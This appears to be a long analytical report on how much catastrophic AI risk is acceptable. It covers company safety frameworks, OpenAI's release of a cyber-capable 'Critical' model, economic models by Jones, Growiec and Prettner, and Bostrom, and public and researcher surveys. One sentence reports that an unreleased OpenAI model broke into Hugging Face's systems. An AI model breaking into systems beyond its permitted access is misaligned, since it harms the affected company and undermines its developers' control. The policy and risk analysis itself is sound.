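At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how people would use a model, so a company could keep the promise without stating a probability. Governments at the summit said they also intended to identify thresholds for severe risk.

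The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must explain and justify their criteria for accepting large-scale risks, divide those risks into measurable tiers, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also include an estimate of risk. Each company therefore chooses how much risk to accept, but must defend its choice to EU officials.

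California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Britain's 2001 criterion for industrial sites had a similar threshold of 50 deaths, but it also set a limit on how often such an accident could be expected, which the Californian law does not.

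In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI compared 12 companies' written frameworks with 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and two other researchers reviewed the first scores for consistency. In the 2026 revision, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

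The companies did even worse on defining a risk tolerance, which the researchers describe as the maximum risk a company will accept, in both probability and severity. Only three companies scored above 10%.

| Company | Harm named in its framework | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | 22% |
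| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain weapons or cyberattacks | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", left undefined | Below 10% |

None of the 12 gave a maximum acceptable probability for the harm it wanted to prevent. They also scored almost zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to tolerate, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint.

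These scores rate companies' documents, so a careful company that publishes little can score lower than a careless one that writes well. A company could also raise its score by inventing a probability, without making its models safer. Even an arbitrary number would be useful, though, because outsiders could see if the company later relaxed it.

Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both allowed the company to consider rivals' practices when judging whether its own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had already released an equally dangerous model without such safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk. But if every company reasoned this way, the total risk would keep growing. In 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. It argued that if it paused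 while others continued, less cautious rivals would dominate.

### OpenAI releases a "Critical" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

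On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model could work without human direction to find previously unknown security holes and ways to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems. On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

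At release, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools and warned that its safeguards could block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

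The threshold had real effects, but crossing it did not determine whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI still had to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and its framework gave no probability to compare that risk with. Two people could agree that Astra was rated correctly and that its safeguards worked as described, yet disagree about releasing it because only one of them would accept a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that killed thousands.

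OpenAI also had little time to decide much of what "Critical" required. Stelling and colleagues had found that its framework described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. The release came 27 days after the first warning. During that time, OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Revising rules after an accident is reasonable, but Koessler and colleagues wanted limits fixed in advance so that a company could not adjust them to suit a model it had already built.

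OpenAI has since become more cautious. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, uses safety cases, and requires a safety review before a model is used internally and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI had also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". An internal advisory group may review the answer, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it, but the public has no say in choosing the members of either.

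## Models of how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify, 2022–2026

OpenAI judges each release without saying what probability of disaster it would accept. Since 2023, several economists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have tried to calculate such a probability, based on how much people might benefit from advanced AI if it goes well.

They all use the same comparison. Call the value of the future without the technology *V*₀, its value if the technology succeeds *V*₁, and the value of extinction zero. A gamble with a probability *p* of extinction is worth (1 − *p*) × *V*₁ on average, so it beats refusing as long as *p* is below the break-even risk:

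break-even risk = 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁

This is the same as the earlier formula, *B*/(*B* + *H*), with a gain of *V*₁ − *V*₀ and a loss of *V*₀. The break-even risk is 9% if success would make the future 10% better, 50% if it would make the future twice as good, and 99% if it would make the future a hundred times as good. Calculating it requires a judgment about what makes one future better than another, and by how much, but no estimate of how dangerous AI is.

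### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagined an AI that would raise annual growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% but might kill everyone. He valued the future mainly by how much people can consume. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

To compare money with survival, he needed a dollar value for a year of life. American estimates put the value of preventing a 40-year-old's death at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes annually.

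In Jones's simpler model, society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year adds 10% to consumption and carries a fixed risk of extinction. A year of life in the model is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so running the AI for another year is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, and society should switch the AI off at once. The recommendation depends on the risk figure, and Jones calls both figures "completely made up".

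Even at 1%, society should stop eventually, because a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption as people get richer. How soon depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

In Jones's model, a society with γ at 1 runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer, and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, it accepts a 2% chance.

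Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. He also considered an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and one that halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
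| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The table gives the break-even risk in each case. Even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because Jones's assumptions limit how much money can improve life. With γ at 2, they put an average American life today at 6 on a scale where death is 0 and no amount of money can take anyone past 7. Infinite wealth can therefore improve life by at most a sixth, and ordinary growth would provide some of that improvement anyway.

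With Jones's discounting, the total value of the future, *V*₀, is about 325 in units of one year's present consumption. Growth of 10% raises it to 342, and infinite consumption raises it to 350. Combining 10% growth with a halved death rate raises it to 458, because people get more years of a life that is already good. Life-extending medicine can therefore justify a much larger risk of extinction than higher consumption alone.

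Jones prefers values of γ above 1, as many economists do. At 1 or below, his formula would justify any extinction risk short of certainty in exchange for a chance at infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. But no one has observed how people behave when they are 55 times as rich, so the choice of γ relies on behaviour at ordinary incomes.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption. They would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while the average American would accept 1.7% and someone twice as rich 0.8%. Poor and rich countries could therefore want different limits on risk even if they agreed on every fact about AI, provided the poor countries expected to share in the growth.

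### A planner who tolerates almost nothing

Growiec and Prettner (2025, revised April 2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached much lower limits with a similar method. In their main scenario, AI takes over the economy's important decisions and growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. If the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, everyone dies immediately. They asked how high a probability of extinction a planner acting for humanity's benefit would tolerate.

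With a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would tolerate a 45% risk if γ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. The 0.28% figure comes from their table, which lists it as the fraction 0.0028, though their text gives it as 0.0028%. They consider a γ of 1.5 realistic and conclude that the world is spending far too little on making AI safe.

At γ = 2, Jones would accept a risk about 6,000 times as large as Growiec and Prettner would for infinite consumption. The difference comes mostly from how they value a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results fit a present level about 47,000 times that minimum.

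If those units are dollars, a year of life on one dollar is as bad as death, and a year at today's standard of living is worth about 430 years' consumption ($20 million) with γ at 1.5, or 47,000 years' consumption ($2.2 billion) with γ at 2. No health service spends close to either amount to give one patient another year. Replacing these values with Jones's figure of six years' consumption, and changing nothing else, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16% with γ at 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% with γ at 2.

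The near-zero limits depend on how far above the minimum people already live, as well as on the planner's caution, and the paper gives little reason for setting the minimum so low. Growiec and Prettner do warn that this use of the standard formula is "uncharted territory".

The planner also gives little weight to the distant future. With γ at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for 30% growth, as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a 3% discount rate, everything after 196 years makes up only 0.28% of the future's value, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

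### Bostrom's risky surgery

Jones found that longer lives could justify a larger gamble than greater wealth could. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, based his whole argument on that point. He expects that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He deliberately considered only the interests of people alive today.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Nick Bostrom argues that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will probably die within decades. He thinks comparing its development to Russian roulette overlooks this, because a player who refuses to pull the trigger walks away healthy.

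Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has only a small chance of dying on any one day, but the disease will kill them within months. The operation could kill them today or give them many healthy years. A sensible patient might accept a large risk of dying in surgery, because refusing it isn't safe either.

The arithmetic behind his best-known figure is short. An average person has about 40 years left. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, and someone who kept that risk for life would live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

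(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom's calculation shows only when life expectancy would rise. He does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable, and he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The title of his results table, "Acceptable AI-risk", could give the opposite impression.

Under his assumptions about death rates, the figure also changes a lot if AI offers smaller benefits or people care less about the distant future.

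| What success would bring | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33% |
| 60 years, with life twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year, with life twice as good | 72% |

Bostrom also considers that an extra year may matter less to someone who already expects to live a thousand. He points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. To represent this, he uses a curvature of 0.26 from health economics, which is the same kind of number as γ but applies to years of healthy life instead of money.

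This correction is mild, lowering the 97% from the simple comparison only to about 93%. Someone with this curvature would refuse the coin toss but would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining time. Probably few healthy 40-year-olds would take that offer.

### Waiting until it is safer

The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Most of Bostrom's paper is about a third option, building it later, and how long to wait. He assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people die at a constant rate of one in 40 per year.

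Suppose the risk today is 50%. His formula for the best launch date gives the following results.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The wait is short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. But the risk worth accepting falls steeply as research gets faster. If safety work can halve the risk every year, launching at 50% is a bad mistake, even though 50% is far below 97%. The same danger can be worth accepting if the only alternative is never launching, but foolish to accept if the launch could wait four years, which fits Fischhoff's argument that people accept options rather than risks.

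Bostrom's constant death rate also makes waiting look more harmful than it is. He assumes that one in 40 people die each year, or 2.5%, but the actual figure is about 0.76% (62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people). With that lower rate, his formula raises the best wait in the 5% case from 8.8 years to 28, and the risk at launch falls to 12%. But 28 years is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the best wait in this case is somewhere between the two figures.

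Bostrom's fuller models allow the pace of research to vary. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test that system and use its abilities in their research. In most of his scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of a few months or years at that point. In some, it also includes reaching that point sooner, a combination he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

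He added imperfect safety tests to one version of the model. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass such a test four times out of five, so a single pass would be weak evidence of safety. Developers would do better to decide when to launch based on a series of results than to fix a date in advance.

Developers might not pause at the right moment. A company's reasons to release a system are strongest once it is finished, and Bostrom concedes that the leading developer may be only a few months ahead of its rivals. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to military projects or less careful countries, computing power might build up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent. These worries are reasonable, but he does not assign them probabilities, so readers cannot tell from his models whether they outweigh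 the safety gained.

Jones did not include delay in his calculations but acknowledged that it could be best to delay AI until further research no longer reduced the risk. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended Jones's model to include a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in the paper's original table of pauses, and the corrected results include cases in which some delay is best.

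### The old, the young and the left out

Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the 40-year average. If an 80-year-old has nine years left and a 20-year-old has 60, their break-even risks are about 78% and 34%, respectively, given Bostrom's 3% discount rate and the promise of 1,400 years of life.

The 20-year-old and the 80-year-old differ even more about timing. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone. Delaying the launch by a year would barely reduce their chance of living to benefit from it, so they could wait decades while researchers made it safer, but the 80-year-old could not wait that long.

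Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict over when to launch. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait. He rejects the objection that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so a planner should protect the young first, arguing that such a life seems complete to us only because old age brings illness and decline. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

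That study shows that old people value their lives, which is a reason both to want a cure and to avoid risking death for one. Patients who refuse to give up even two months of life for perfect health do not seem eager to risk all their remaining time on a cure.

All these calculations also assume that everybody gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, and the break-even risk based on that average would still be 77%. But nine people in ten would face the danger and gain no extra years, so on this measure their break-even risk would be zero. This is the problem Fischhoff raised about the child living next to a factory. Jones's finding that the poor should accept larger gambles has the same weakness, because it depends on AI's owners sharing what AI produces.

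### People who have not been born

The most common objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it ignores everyone who might live after us. The same formula can include future people, but that doesn't always lower the break-even risk, because although extinction would prevent them from existing, they would also benefit from AI if it went well.

Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it and AI would make each year twice as good. If the choice is to build the AI now or never, *V*₁ is twice *V*₀ and the break-even risk is 50%, the same as it would be with a thousand years ahead. If we could instead wait a century and then build it safely, we would lose only 100 years of improvement out of a million by waiting, and the break-even risk would fall to one in 20,000. With a billion years ahead, it would fall to one in 20 million.

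The break-even risk therefore depends most on whether refusing AI today gives up its benefits for good. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. If humanity could wait at no risk, a long enough future would lower the break-even risk towards limits as strict as Tonn's. But if the century of delay carried a 1% chance of extinction from other causes, such as engineered diseases, the break-even risk could not fall much below 1%.

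Jones's results are also sensitive to the discount rate. When he lowered it, giving the future more weight, the break-even risk for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. But when AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised the break-even risk from about 30% to 91%. A lower death rate leaves more people alive in every later generation, and with almost no discounting, those extra lives account for most of the total.

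The 91% figure relies on the assumption that the death rate in Jones's model never improves without AI. If ordinary medicine achieved the same reduction a century later than AI, the figure for γ = 2 would drop by more than half, to about 39%, which is still high.

Another problem is that Jones and Bostrom treat a chance of killing everyone as equal to the certain death of the same share of the population. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure could also stand for the expected fraction of people killed. Almost anyone would find it monstrous to kill 96% of humanity so that the other 4% could live another 1,400 years each, but on that reading it would count as a gain in his simple comparison, because the average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56.

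A defender could fairly answer that deliberately killing people is worse than running a risk, and that the gamble at least gives everyone the same chance, but the calculation includes neither point. For anyone who cares about humanity's future, the gamble is in one respect worse than the massacre, because the 4% who survive the massacre could have children, while extinction would leave no one. Jones recognizes that many people see a risk of extinction as different from an equal risk of individual death, and says this could justify lower limits.

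Growiec and Prettner offer a reason for the difference. A species can survive when some members risk their own lives, because others carry on the population, but it could die out if everyone took the same gamble at once. If so, people will accept larger risks for themselves than they would for humanity.

### Nobody signed the form

Surgery usually requires the patient's consent, and the Swedish mathematician Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent in his paper. Häggström grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

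A majority vote against developing superintelligence would also bind people who never agreed to it. A woman dying of cancer might gladly accept the risk, and if the majority refuses, she will die of a disease that superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom's surgery analogy is strongest for someone in her position. But voters can reverse a refusal the next year, which they could not do with an extinction.

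Even if a majority consented, billions of people could be outvoted, and children and future generations would have no vote. Voters would also struggle to give informed consent. The public estimates of the risk collected by Growiec and Prettner range from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky), so a voter willing to accept a 1% risk would not know which way to vote.

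A small number of executives and politicians currently make the decision. Growiec and Prettner suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks and may feel that competition forces them to. They suggest that the results with γ at 1 or below may describe how these leaders would act. By their figures, lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 45%, so this limit depends heavily on whose preferences are used.

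Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but he argues that it roughly cancels out, because the old would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the young would hurry for their grandparents'. Many people also want humanity to continue, or want a world they can recognize, and Bostrom's calculation gives these wishes no weight. Häggström guesses, though he cites no survey evidence, that the average person would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% risk of killing everyone.

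Some of the inputs come from people's real choices. Economists often derive figures like Jones's $10 million from wages in dangerous jobs. At that price, a worker would want about $1,000 to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Growiec and Prettner take their range for γ from studies of economic behaviour, and Bostrom's 0.26 comes from research on how people value years of health.

These revealed and expressed preferences concern much smaller risks. The worker who takes the $1,000 is risking one death, which their children and friends would survive. Jones uses that price to judge a gamble that could kill the children and friends too, with a probability of death hundreds of times higher. The growth rates, the 1,400 years and the speed of safety research are all assumptions. None of the three models uses data on how large a chance of extinction people say they would accept, although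 researchers have put that question to the public in several surveys.

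## Surveys on the risk people would accept from AI, 2023–2026

Pollsters have often asked the public about AI and extinction, but mostly about how likely extinction is or what governments should do. Very few surveys include a question about how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept.

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) comes closest to measuring how much risk people would accept from AI. Researchers at an Australian university surveyed 933 Australians. They compiled their technical report on 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange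 for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

### Airline safety and the factor of 4,000

Noetel concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than Australians expect it to be. He counts about 150 deaths a year from commercial flights, so a hazard 4,000 times as deadly would kill an average of 600,000 people a year. He bases his estimate of AI's risk on forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%.

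His article doesn't show the calculation, but those percentages match results from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. AI specialists gave 12% and 3%.

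If extinction killed all 8.2 billion people and any lesser catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of them, the superforecasters' figures would imply about 45 million expected deaths by 2100. That is roughly 600,000 a year over 75 years, or 4,000 times the yearly aviation toll of 150. The specialists' figures would imply 4.3 million a year, or about 28,000 times the aviation toll. Noetel reports that AI experts' estimates make AI 30,000 times riskier, so he probably got both numbers from a similar calculation.

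The aviation figure is a little low. The airline industry counted 244 deaths on board in 2024 and 394 in 2025, with a five-year average of 198 a year (ATC News, *IATA Releases 2025 Safety Report*). The factor of 4,000 would still be about 3,000 using the average, or about 1,500 using the 2025 toll.

It is much less clear that 94% of Australians want AI to kill no more than 150 people a year. Few of them can have known how many people die in airliners. They probably took "aviation" to mean "very safe", and would have wanted lifts or tap water to be just as safe. Converting their answer into a death toll makes it more precise than they intended.

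The choice of comparison also matters a great deal. The table shows the average person's yearly risk, calculated by dividing each death toll by the world's population. For a hazard that kills everyone at once, this figure is also the yearly chance of extinction.

| Standard or estimate | Deaths a year worldwide | Average yearly risk per person |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation, Noetel's figure | 150 | 1 in 55 million |
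| Commercial aviation in 2025 | 394 | 1 in 21 million |
| Britain's "broadly acceptable" level | 8,200 | 1 in a million |
| AI, from the superforecasters' estimates | 600,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Britain's upper limit for the public | 820,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Road traffic | 1.2 million | 1 in 7,000 |
| AI, from the specialists' estimates | 4.3 million | 1 in 1,900 |

If the researchers had asked whether AI should be at least as safe as driving, most people would presumably have agreed. AI already meets that standard by the superforecasters' estimates. The same forecasts that produced the headline about AI being about 4,000 times as dangerous as flying could have produced one about it being twice as safe as driving. The estimated risk also falls just inside the upper limit that the Health and Safety Executive set for people living near a nuclear station. But the British regulator never meant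 that limit to cover something that could kill everybody, so meeting it doesn't make the risk tolerable.

The question also didn't mention what people might have to give up for more safety, a weakness it shares with the 1978 questionnaire. Respondents could ask for AI to be as safe as flying without considering whether they would still want that if it delayed a cure for cancer by 30 years.

### Refusing a one per cent risk

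SARA's 1% question is more useful because it names both a probability and a benefit, and it can be compared with the economic models. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, living 60 more years instead of 40 justifies any risk of death below 33%. The Australians were offered those 20 extra years and a solution to climate change, and half of them refused a 1% risk.

Some respondents may have cared about more than their own lifespan. Their refusal gives some support to Häggström's guess that the average person would turn down even a thousand years of life at that risk. However, the survey offered a much smaller extension, and a "catastrophic" risk could mean something short of extinction.

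We don't know how much risk the people who refused would have accepted. Someone who turns down 1% might accept 0.9%, one in a billion, or none. We also don't know how far above 1% the others would have gone.

Noetel writes that even the lowest expert estimates of the risk far exceed what the public will tolerate. That is true if the aviation answer is the public's threshold. But half of the sample did not refuse a 1% risk, and the lowest estimate he cites is 2%, only twice as high.

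If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample expected airline-level safety but did not refuse the 1% gamble. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. At 150 deaths a year, aviation would take about 55,000 years to cause that many. These respondents may have been willing to take a much larger risk for a much larger benefit, which would be sensible, or they may simply have thought of 1% as a small number.

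The question about delay has respondents compare two options, which is how Fischhoff thought people should choose. The 80% who supported a ten-year delay would rather wait for a 0.5% risk than take a 5% risk now. They did not say they would accept a 0.5% risk after the ten years, and most respondents supported delays of up to 50 years.

Respondents might have answered differently if the question had included what people could lose from a delay. Bostrom would point out that about 620 million people will die in the next ten years, and that launching AI sooner might save many of them. If a successful launch would bring 1,400 years of life, as he assumes, launching now at a 5% risk gives people alive today an average of 1,330 years. Waiting ten years to reduce the risk to 0.5% gives them about 1,300, because roughly 7% of them would die first. These averages are so close that someone who cared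 even slightly about future generations would wait. Most respondents probably weren't thinking about 1,400-year lifespans.

An informal online poll asked effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, what probability of "doom" would make it unacceptable to develop human-level AI. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people answered, so the result is anecdotal. One participant argued for 80%, and another objected that the question amounts to asking how many people you are willing to kill on average.

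The participants also disagreed about what counted as doom. Of the 21 who answered a separate question about this, about 80% did not include humanity losing control to AI. A person could therefore set a limit of 1% for extinction but accept a much higher chance of losing control, and a survey that combined the two outcomes would not show this.

### Pausing, slowing or waiting for proof

Most polls describe the trade-off in words instead of numbers. On 13–15 September 2026, the London company Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% thought AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

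This question does mention a benefit, but each answer combines a policy with a reason for it, so someone who thinks today's AI is nowhere near good enough and still wants a pause has no suitable answer. The timing may also have affected the responses, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had recently called for slower development.

Public First also asked how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity one day. Of the respondents, 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% called it "significant" and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw at least a moderate risk but did not choose to pause. Some of them may have been undecided or expected China to carry on regardless. Others were presumably willing to take the risk, but "moderate" could mean a 2% chance to one person and 40% to another.

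Of the people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% wanted a pause and 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 44% and 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The two groups may therefore differ mainly in how dangerous they think AI is, rather than in how much danger they would accept.

Other pollsters got different results by offering different choices. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published three days after Public First finished polling, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. The two polls may be compatible, because someone who would choose "slow down" if offered it might choose "pause" when the only alternative is to carry on.

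*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) let people choose between accelerating AI progress, maintaining its pace, slowing it and pausing it indefinitely. The word "indefinitely" matters because a person might support a two-year pause but strongly oppose one that could last forever.

For the *AI attitudes report August 2025* (2025) from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, participants scored three approaches out of ten: strict rules "even if it slows down innovation", minimal rules, and a "balanced approach". The balanced approach was the clear favourite. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) reports that the foundation left this option out of a national survey the following January, and 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones. A campaigner could cite either result, depending on whether they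 wanted to present Australians as moderate or as wanting a crackdown.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. It reported that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable, and that 5% wanted companies to build it as fast as possible.

The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions and people who would never accept it. Those who would wait for proof might also disagree about what counts as proof. An engineer might consider a system proven safe if the yearly chance of disaster were below one in a million, while someone else might expect a guarantee, which no developer of any technology can give.

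### What AI researchers say about risk and benefit

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

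When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% of the researchers named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues present this result as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate.

The point about researchers' priorities is fair, but it doesn't show that they consider extinction unlikely or acceptable. A man may worry more about losing his job than about a fatal heart attack, even if he thinks he has a 5% chance of one. Another 4% of the researchers named alignment and control, the problem of making AI do what people want, and some of them could have had extinction in mind.

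AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016, asks for probabilities instead. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes three randomly assigned versions of the group's extinction question. The first asked for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second specified a failure to control AI as the cause, and the third limited the period to 100 years.

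The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. The 10% is odd because a failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Different people answered each version, but the group assigned the versions at random, so differences between respondents probably don't fully explain the result. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

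Critics of the AI Impacts survey have mostly objected to its framing. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking experts for a probability conceals how uncertain they are. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many questions are written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk.

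AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers skewed the results. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started their survey. They analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited.

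Familiarity with AI safety may affect how concerned people are about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little about the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who know least are the least concerned. AI Impacts found only slightly higher estimates of the risk among people who had thought about the subject a lot.

Combining the two large surveys gives an estimate of how much risk researchers tolerate. If both samples represent the same population, half of AI researchers think the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is at least 5%, and 87% think the benefits of AI at least balance its risks. At least 37% must then hold both views. These researchers seem willing to accept at least a 5% chance of such an outcome in exchange for AI's benefits.

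This inference is doubtful because a researcher who answers a general question about risks and benefits may be thinking of misinformation and medical scans, not extinction. The same person might answer differently if the question included their own 5% estimate. Nobody seems to have asked researchers both questions together, which would be easy and would tell us much more about their tolerance for risk than either survey does alone.

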